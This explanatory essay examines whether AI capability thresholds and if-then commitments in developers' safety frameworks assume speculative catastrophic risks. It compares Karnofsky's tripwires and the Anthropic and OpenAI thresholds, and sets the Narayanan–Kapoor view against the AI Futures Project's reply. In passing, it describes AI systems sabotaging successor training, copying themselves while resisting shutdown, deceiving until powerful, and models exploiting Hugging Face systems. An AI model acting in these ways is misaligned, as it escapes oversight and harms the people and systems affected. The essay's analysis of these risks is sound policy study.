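# Do capability thresholds for AI presuppose speculative catastrophic risks?

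## What if-then commitments are, and the claim that they take no side

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model until they are. In the usual example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company behind it must make sure that customers cannot easily get that help. Since 2023 a dozen companies have published documents that follow this idea more or less closely, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. Supporters present if-then commitments as common ground for people who disagree about how large or how near the dangers of AI are. Critics reply that the choice of capability X already depends on beliefs about danger.

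### How the parts fit together

The commitments apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them at great expense. What a model learns in training is stored in a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Customers normally use the model through the developer's website or software, without access to the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights, either by theft or because the developer has made them public, can run the model privately and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

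A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a specified harmful ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise if-then commitments, describes a range of such tests in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In the ideal experiment, capable people without expertise would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and the researchers would compare success rates. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps and use a harmless organism. Those tests are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most developers relied on cheaper ones, such as exam questions in biology or chemistry. The questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably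 lacks the dangerous ability, but a good score leaves open whether the model has it.

Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from leading to harm. Some restrict how the model is used. For example, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests, or run a second AI system that detects and blocks them. Others protect the model's weights from theft. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to set out its thresholds, tests and safeguards.

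Karnofsky's worked example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The commitment takes effect if a model could advise that person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

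The level of ability that triggers the "then" part is the capability threshold, or tripwire. Because tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to build, a developer may act when results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. To build in this margin, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its first policy that it would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model), with a sixfold safety buffer. A year later, the company acknowledged on its page of policy updates (2026) that its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind and that it had relied instead on observation and rough estimates.

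### From one company's policy to law

Karnofsky recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the approach in 2023 and pitch it to companies. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies agreed to write similar documents, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model. Karnofsky's primer, published later in 2024, did much to spread the name "if-then commitments", though he credits the phrase to another paper.

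According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. A framework does not necessarily include an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A comparison of METR's lists shows that only six of these nine (all but Magic's, Amazon's and xAI's) also set conditions for halting both deployment and development.

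The laws mostly address the "if" and leave the rest to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks, as Anthropic noted in announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026). Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

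Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and the measures they require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps a table of thresholds, but beside each it lists both what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are usually stricter, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), preferred this candour to promises that the company would not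 keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone judging a framework at the end of 2026 therefore has to check what, if anything, the developer must do once a model crosses a threshold.

### Karnofsky's neutrality argument

Some people think that AI could soon give novices the means to build terrible weapons, and others think this is very far off or will never happen. Karnofsky argues that they can adopt an if-then commitment without settling this disagreement, because they need only agree that certain situations "would require certain risk mitigations if they came to pass". People who expect the capability soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who don't can expect the commitment to involve little more than running tests.

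He gives no formula, but the bargain is easy to write down. Let *c* be the cost of the tests, *p* the probability that a model trips the threshold in the period at issue, *K* the cost of the safeguards and any delay, and *B* the value of the harm that the safeguards then prevent. The commitment is worth

*p*(*B* − *K*) − *c*.

Two people who disagree only about *p* can both sign the commitment. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away puts *p* near zero and expects to lose about *c*, while someone who thinks it is imminent puts *p* high and expects a large gain if *B* is larger than *K*.

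The sceptic's loss stays small only while *p* is small. Once a model crosses the threshold, *K* matters, and Anthropic's experience gives some idea of its size. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it describes the burden on its operations as reasonable. But Karnofsky, who has worked there full-time since January 2025, says the filters needed help from busy teams across the company and sometimes blocked legitimate customers, and he remains "pretty uncertain" that the goal deserved all the effort it got. The higher thresholds in the old policy carried a much larger burden because they required protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without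 pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

In the original primer, Karnofsky conceded that whether a given commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and he assumed for his example that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The danger also depends on factors outside AI. For instance, tight control of DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. He thought if-then commitments were poorly suited to risks that build up through many small incidents, where noticing problems and reacting may work better than committing in advance. They are meant for a small number of discrete, preventable catastrophes, which excludes much of what worries other people who study AI, such as slowly growing inequality or the steady accumulation of bad automated decisions.

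### Timing and content

Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments are neutral about timing, meaning that people can accept one without agreeing on when a danger will arrive. This is easily confused with neutrality about content, which would mean that people could also accept one without agreeing on which dangers count and how to respond to them. Karnofsky does not claim neutrality about content, and on his own description he could not, since the parties must agree that certain situations call for certain safeguards.

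In the formula, content is the comparison of *B* with *K*. Someone may expect AI to become very capable quite soon but doubt that the ability named in the threshold would lead to much harm. For this person *p* is high and *B* is small, so the commitment looks like a near-certain burden with little benefit. Telling them that they need not believe the danger is imminent does not answer their objection, which is about how much harm the ability would cause.

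The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They hold that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because products, work habits and institutions change slowly. They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which on their account is a poor guide to what will happen in the world. For example, they point out that a model's high score on the bar exam reveals very little about its ability to practise law.

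The origins of the thresholds confirm that they contain assumptions about risk. In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the safeguards in Anthropic's old policy came from abstract views about "what risk mitigations would make risk low for the threat models in question". A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. Anthropic also expected that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it reports that this mostly did not happen.

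The if-then form itself still takes no side, since a company or legislature could write such a rule about wrongful denials of welfare benefits as easily as one about pathogens. In practice, though, capability thresholds have gone together with catastrophic risks. Some frameworks cover a wider range of harms. The software company Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes and insecure computer code, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale, but both are among the three frameworks in which METR found no capability thresholds.

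Karnofsky has two replies about content. First, the same safeguard often protects against many dangers. He observes that strong security for model weights would probably be useful even against risks nobody has thought of yet, so people with different fears may still want it. Second, the research that a threshold calls for can test the threat model behind it. In one experiment he describes, novices consult a human expert over a chat program, in place of a future AI model, and researchers measure how much further they get than novices without one. If expert advice made little difference, the case for the threshold would weaken. Both replies are fair, but they support particular safeguards and thresholds on their merits and do not show that the commitments take no side.

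Even neutrality about timing depends on a threshold's wording. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which the company treats as met if, among other conditions, it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress with automation as a plausible cause. On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from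 them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that those models had not crossed it.

A company has a sensible reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research that caused it, and waiting for them means acting late. But someone who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept that the "if" condition has been met. Zinner notes that the public cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, along with other material. With a threshold of this sort, the argument about how near the danger is becomes part of deciding whether the commitment applies.

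Some proposals are no longer neutral about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws that include limits on how fast AI systems improve their own successors and a slower pace at the frontier generally. His reason is that AI development has reached its "most treacherous stretch". Someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept Karnofsky's reason but not Amodei's.

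### The critics and their charges

The objections come from three overlapping groups. One group holds the normal-technology view, that AI will spread and come under control much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that the triggers contain catastrophic threat models, so adopting a threshold already means accepting a story about how a model's ability leads to disaster.

Scholars who hold the evidence-first view want costly or restrictive AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. They object that if-then commitments allow precautions against hypothetical harms, since a developer, or eventually a government, may restrict a model because of what it might enable before anyone has shown that it does.

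The remaining charge, made by investors and officials who oppose regulation, is that the commitments entrench the frontier developers' own view of risk, to the developers' advantage. On this view, the companies choose the dangers and write the tests, and their documents then become the model for law. Long Yue, reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in June 2026, described a version of this complaint after Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing frontier AI. Critics said the appeal extended the company's strategy of "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to turn regulators against competitors and especially against models with public weights. A market analyst who posts as Serenity thought Anthropic was asking everyone else to stop while it was ahead. These critics were objecting to a proposed slowdown. Capability thresholds raise the same suspicion,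 but the case against them needs its own evidence about who chose the risks and who gained.

Commentators sometimes call all these people optimists, a loose label that many of them would not choose. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts, expect AI to bring harms such as inequality, and write that society "can and must" regulate new uses of AI where the consequences of error are high. An investor who wants no new rules shares little with them except doubt about the frontier developers' account of catastrophe. Critics on the opposite side object that the frameworks assume AI will progress gradually enough for tests to catch each threshold in time.

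Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the fullest statement of the normal-technology view, but using it against capability thresholds relies partly on inference. In the sections on risk and policy, they criticize nonproliferation (efforts to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities) and the practice of assessing risks in advance, but they do not mention if-then commitments. The inference is strongest where the "then" part requires a developer to keep others from obtaining a model's weights, since that is clearly nonproliferation. It is weaker where the safeguard is a filter that blocks a few dangerous topics and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone.

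## How to find the threat model inside a threshold

An ability does damage only when someone, or some AI system, uses it and nothing stops them. Developers usually write down the ability and leave the reader to work out much of the threat model. Six questions will recover most of it:

1. Who would cause the harm?
2. How much skill, money and time do they have?
3. What must the model be able to do, for them or on its own?
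4. What harm would follow, and how bad must it be to count?
5. How much could the same people do with the tools they already have?
6. Which defences outside the model would have to fail?

Each answer is a fact that someone could check today, an estimate of how the world works, a choice about how much risk to accept, or, often, a mixture of these. Evidence can overturn an estimate but cannot settle how much risk is too much.

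### Karnofsky's tripwire, part by part

The weapons tripwire in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment is good to practise on because he attached numbers to it. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one part while keeping the others fixed.

| Part | Karnofsky's answer | Kind of claim | If it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A malicious person with a college education and no deep expertise | A choice, based on an estimate of who would try | A trained biologist needs less help, so a weaker model trips the threshold |
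| Resources | Perhaps $50,000 and six months | A choice, based on the same estimate | With $500,000 and two years, a weaker model trips it |
| Capability | Interactive advice that gives this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent | The figure is a choice; whether a model reaches it is an estimate | At 1 percent a weaker model trips it; at 50 percent only a stronger one does |
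| Harm | The release of a "catastrophically damaging" weapon | The cut-off is a choice; the damage a weapon would do is an estimate | If only a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 counts, fewer weapons qualify and the threshold trips later |
| Existing tools | Search engines and textbooks, with no human expert to ask | A choice of comparison | If the comparison group also has older AI models, a new model adds less |
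| Outside defences | The person can still get the materials, such as made-to-order DNA | An estimate, which new policy could make false | If suppliers reliably stop dangerous orders, the threshold trips later or never |

The background includes the facts that few people have the expertise to develop such a weapon and that terrorists have tried to cause mass casualties with chemical and biological weapons. The main estimate is that an expert could remotely guide a novice to success. Researchers were still testing this with human advisers in 2024.

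The risk implied by the 10 percent figure depends on how many people would try, which the tripwire doesn't specify. If ten people with this profile made independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65 percent. With a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 10 percent. Someone who thinks almost nobody would try could reasonably set the figure much higher than Karnofsky did.

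His wording also sets an absolute level of success, which may not reflect how much difference the model makes. Imagine that the novice would succeed 9 percent of the time with textbooks alone and 11 percent with the model. The model crosses the threshold but adds only two percentage points. If it had raised the chance from 1 percent to 9 percent, it would have made success nine times as likely without crossing the threshold. Karnofsky's ideal experiment does include a control group without the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), a sequel to the primer, also requires that a tripwire capability pose a risk beyond those society already faces. A reader should still check whether a given threshold includes the comparison or only the absolute level.

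The harm part leaves even more room for interpretation. The primer gives no exact cut-off for a catastrophe, but offers Covid-19 as a reference point, with 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. In the sequel, Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion. The output lost to Covid-19 is 138 times the larger of those amounts, so two people who both say "catastrophic" could have quite different lists of weapons in mind.

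### The developers' own wording

Karnofsky observed in December 2024 that AI companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they arrived at them, and that none of the threat models behind his own candidate thresholds had yet been the subject of an in-depth public report. Readers therefore have to infer the threat model mostly from a threshold's wording. One of Karnofsky's candidates is about AI helping people with little expertise to make known kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each have a similar threshold, as did Google DeepMind's 2024 framework.

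| Developer | Actor | Help from the model | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | They create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
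| Google DeepMind, 2024, as quoted by Karnofsky | Non-experts | "Significantly enabling" them to develop known biological threats | A greater ability to cause "severe harm" | "Other means" |

None of the three company thresholds gives a budget, a deadline or a success rate, or mentions outside defences. The companies wrote "significantly" or "meaningfully" instead of a figure like Karnofsky's 10 percent, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

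OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline greatly affects what the threshold measures. By 2026, a novice could get a good deal of help from older or freely downloadable models. Comparing a new model with those would measure its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what people can already do. OpenAI instead compares it with the tools of 2021, which measures roughly what AI as a whole has added, so the tenth model to offer the same dangerous help counts as much as the first. A critic who thinks safeguards on the tenth model achieve little is objecting to the baseline, and can do so without disputing the threat.

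Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons shows how much depends on the actor. The company imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would replace a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Such teams are far rarer than novices, but each is far more dangerous. The actor also affects the "then" part. Because a team like this might steal the model's weights or work steadily at defeating its filters, Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry at this threshold than it does for the novice.

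### Thresholds for automated AI research

The six questions have vaguer answers when a threshold concerns AI research. The worry is that AI systems able to do AI researchers' work would speed up the development of their successors, and dangerous abilities would then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

Anthropic would count its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubled. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally add up to a ninefold improvement in a year, so a doubled pace would fit two such years into one and give an 81-fold improvement. OpenAI puts its highest threshold at a superhuman AI research scientist, or at a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.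 The baselines differ somewhat, but two companies with much the same fear have set their thresholds at a doubling and at a fivefold speed-up, and neither figure follows from evidence about where the danger starts.

In these thresholds the actor could be a state that steals the weights, a rogue employee or the AI system itself. The harm is open-ended. Anthropic refers to threats to international security and rapid disruption of the global balance of power, and OpenAI to risks that outrun its ability to oversee its own systems. To get from the capability to a catastrophe, one has to assume that:

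- automating research really does speed up progress, although, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the output;
- faster progress brings dangerous abilities, and not just better products;
- security, oversight and government fail to keep up;
- someone, or some AI system, then uses those abilities to do great harm.

The threshold for helping a novice build a weapon relies on assumptions about attackers, materials and damage, but it starts from a specific dangerous ability. The research threshold needs a similar account of how harm happens, plus several steps that come before it, so it rests on more assumptions. Karnofsky proposed a tripwire of this kind and called the risks behind it, particularly those from power-seeking AI and imbalances of global power, "speculative and highly debatable".

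He also had a reason for the tripwire that needs fewer assumptions. Developers are likely to automate their own research before other kinds, so success there would be an early warning that AI could soon do research in fields such as robotics or weapons. That holds even if AI never sets off a runaway acceleration. A developer can also check its own records for the first step, faster progress, but nobody can run a real trial of the weapons tripwire.

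Even so, the first step has been hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by the same amount, so the overall pace stays level. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. The company wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to put into testable terms.

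Anthropic's threshold for loss of control covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The harm here is a change in the odds, which nobody could observe directly. For example, an AI system might tamper with its successor's training, and the damage might come years later or not at all. But the threshold depends only on what a system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, not on whether AI systems have any such aim. Anthropic thinks a developer should address that question in the safety argument it makes once a model has crossed the threshold, and accepts that this argument can at first be simple and rest mostly on what the AI cannot do.

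### The filters that let a risk in

Before a threshold exists, someone has to decide that a danger deserves one. OpenAI publishes five conditions for this. A danger that meets them becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards. It must be:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
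- severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new, meaning that the same actor could not do it at the same scale and cost with, for example, the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped inform the list. Meta's filters were much the same, except that they used "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and had no separate condition about measurement.

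The filters do keep out some speculation. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI judged that its threat models for two dangers were not mature enough for tracking: AI that copies itself and gathers resources while resisting shutdown, and AI that carries out long attacks without human direction. OpenAI now studies both as "Research Categories", which have no thresholds of their own. Anthropic's first policy used self-copying as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but in October 2024 the company downgraded it to a prompt for more testing. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. Here the trigger came before the threat model, much as the critics suspect, though Anthropic did correct it.

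Plausibility is the weak filter because it requires a pathway but sets no minimum probability. Automated AI research passed it, yet OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" with consequences that are "hard-to-predict". That seems hard to reconcile with requiring an identifiable pathway and tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI can measure how quickly it produces better models, but that speed is only an indirect measure of danger.

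The other filters exclude many harms that aren't speculative. Suppose researchers proved that a widely used model rejects job applications from qualified women more often than those from equally qualified men. Millions of people might be affected, but the harm would fail at least two of OpenAI's conditions. It is not net new, because employers could discriminate with the tools of 2021, and it is remediable, because courts can award compensation and employers can drop the software. A slow loss of trust in news or elections might be harder to repair, but it builds up over years, and no test of a model closely tracks it. The filters select harms mainly by kind, and much less by the strength of the evidence, so they can exclude a documented harm and include one that has never happened.

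A sensible reason for selecting by shape is that preparing in advance is worth most where there is no second chance. Karnofsky gives the contrasting example of an AI model that is very good at fraud. Early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, probably with the help of similar AI, and the banks might well contain the problem before the losses became enormous. The companies also say they deal with other harms elsewhere. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the bar, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But neither statement includes a promise to delay a model because of such harms.

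Different filters produce different lists. Karnofsky included AI that makes political persuasion much cheaper, though he found the damage difficult to quantify. Persuasion appears in neither of OpenAI's lists. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI explains there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Cohere's framework focuses less on catastrophe and covers discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, but it has no capability thresholds. These examples confirm that the usual list of dangers is a choice, but they don't show whether thresholds would work for diffuse harms, because Cohere did not try setting any.

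### What a conditional commits a developer to

Defenders of if-then commitments can answer the charge that thresholds contain catastrophic threat models by pointing out that "If the model can do X, we will do Y" does not assert that any model can do X or ever will be able to.

This is logically correct, but it addresses only sceptics who doubt that the ability will arrive. Others may expect the ability but doubt that it would lead to catastrophe, perhaps because novices fail at the laboratory work however good the advice is. Anyone who adopts the conditional for its stated reason must believe that X without Y would be dangerous enough to justify the burden of Y.

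The formula for the value of a commitment, *p*(*B* − *K*) − *c*, can show how dangerous that is. The benefit *B* has three parts. Let *q* be the chance that a model with the ability, and without the safeguards, leads to the catastrophe. Let *H* be the size of the harm and *r* the share of it that the safeguards prevent. Then *B* = *qrH*, and the safeguards are worth their cost *K* only if

*q* > *K* / (*rH*).

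Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards against Karnofsky's $100 billion catastrophe cost society $1 billion and prevent half the harm. They pay for themselves if *q* is above 2 percent. For a $10 billion catastrophe, the figure is 20 percent. This fits Karnofsky's demand for only a "nontrivial" likelihood of the larger loss but a "substantial" likelihood of the smaller one. A signatory can therefore think the catastrophe quite unlikely and still think the safeguards are worth having, but not if they put *q* at or near zero, as some critics do.

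Signatories may also pay for more than tests before any model crosses a threshold. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as having to "greatly ramp up hiring" in security and several other teams so that its next level of safeguards would be ready in time. Karnofsky counts this as a benefit, since the commitment gave the company a plan and a deadline. But the company has to pay for the preparation even if the dangerous model never arrives. The people who design tests also use the commitment to decide what to look for. Staff who work on pathogens are not working on wrongful denials of welfare benefits, so the choice of condition affects which risks get attention even while the condition remains unmet.

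Once a model crosses a threshold, the consequences for its developer can be large. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures in place by mid-August, when the company still thought only that Astra might qualify. It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was on hold. Monitoring took up roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models were using. Not all of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its models had exploited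 systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident also gave some support to the idea that such models are dangerous. Still, a sceptic who had accepted the threshold expecting it to require only tests would have had reason to feel misled.

The "then" part contains its own assumptions about how the harm would happen. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security against weight theft did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat depended on many people using the model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's refusals) than from stolen weights. If Anthropic had been worried about one well-organised group buying the weights from an employee, it would have needed the protection it removed.

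Above all, the required safeguards apply to the model and its weights. OpenAI does say it will "contribute towards" better pandemic preparedness if a model reaches its highest biological threshold, and Anthropic plans to send policymakers recommendations on early detection of novel weapons. But neither company makes a model's release depend on those other defences, or relaxes its threshold if they improve. A developer could instead write a condition such as "if the model can guide a novice and DNA suppliers do not screen their orders". Karnofsky accepts that "no AI risk is only about AI", but thinks it prudent to prepare for such abilities to appear suddenly in the world as it is. That is a much weaker reason to start with the model for someone who expects years of warning in which suppliers and health services could act.

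## How to tell whether a risk is speculative

Many critics of capability thresholds put *q*, the chance that a dangerous model without safeguards leads to catastrophe, at or near zero, and call the danger speculative. In everyday use, the word means little more than "doubtful". Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines a speculative risk more precisely, as one where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further observation or research could settle whether it is.

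### An asteroid and a nuclear war

Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone deflected the asteroid, its path already determined whether it would hit. The 2 percent reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements settled the question. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge about something already fixed.

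They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the risk at 10 percent over the next decade, the figure mostly reflects decisions that leaders have yet to make and accidents that have yet to happen. More observation is unlikely to move it to 0 or 100 percent. This uncertainty is stochastic, meaning it comes from chance in how events unfold.

A risk of any size can be speculative, because the definition concerns the kind of uncertainty. An asteroid with even odds of hitting the Earth would be just as speculative as YR4. Calling a risk speculative also doesn't imply that people should ignore it. Astronomers responded to YR4, for example, by measuring it again.

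### Why misalignment gets the label

An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Small cases, such as a chatbot producing toxic text, are common. When Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, they mean only misalignment in advanced AI that causes a catastrophe.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give a system that much power before it had proved reliable in less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it rather than give it more important work.

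A deceptive system could get past this process by behaving well until it had enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. They think defenders have several advantages: the ability to examine a model's internals, other AI systems that can detect deception, and protections outside the model, such as financial controls and well-defended infrastructure. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on assumptions that may be false, and researchers could find out whether they hold.

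They separately object to putting numbers on the danger. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a large set of similar past events (a reference class), and a poker player can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasts are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude and that nobody can check as they could an insurer's estimate. In September 2026, for example, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

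Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates, particularly when the policy restricts people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their objection also applies to *q* in the rule that safeguards are worth buying if *q* > *K* / (*rH*). The rule can still show what someone who buys the safeguards must believe, but it can't show that they are right without a grounded value for *q*.

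### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the line between speculative and other risks is incoherent, and that even a coherent one would not justify giving speculative risks low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend giving them low priority, but the group reads them as suggesting it.

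Its main evidence is that forecasts of nuclear war are subjective too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Elsewhere, two sets of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. A forecaster could start from the record of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years but would need to adjust it, because that rate would stay the same even if a president announced an attack on live television. The group adds that someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. It accepts that the AI case is harder, but calls this a difference of degree.

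These figures weaken the argument about probabilities more than they weaken the definition. If wide disagreement and personal judgment make a forecast useless, governments should also ignore forecasts of nuclear war, and few people would want that. The definition is less affected because 16 and 40 percent are both far above zero, and nobody needs research to find out whether nuclear war is possible, since the weapons exist and a country has used them. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that catastrophic misalignment, unlike nuclear war, has not been shown to be possible.

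The AI Futures Project's second argument compares AI with Covid-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's exponential spread, from "base-raters", who doubted the very bad scenarios because the world rarely changes so fast. The group likens the base-raters to people who dismiss AI risk as speculative, and says that many at the time saw "no evidence" for a pandemic because the forecast required unproven assumptions. It objects to treating deep uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

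One correct forecast is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. The group anticipates this objection, citing the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and replies that it wants people to weigh uncertain evidence, not believe every alarm. Covid-19 also had a reference class in earlier pandemics, though the group says people did not treat it that way at the time. The comparison shows only that research settles some questions too late, so whether to wait for it depends on how fast the danger could arrive.

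The group also applies the test to harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust. AI might reduce trust or increase it. Nobody has a precise model of the effect, and research might find no effect, so the risk is speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Experience with social media offers limited evidence, because they themselves describe the research on its harms as inconclusive and contested.

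Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that remedies for lost trust, such as support for a free press, are worth having anyway. That is reasonable, but the case for a remedy would then depend on its cost and intrusiveness rather than on whether the risk is speculative.

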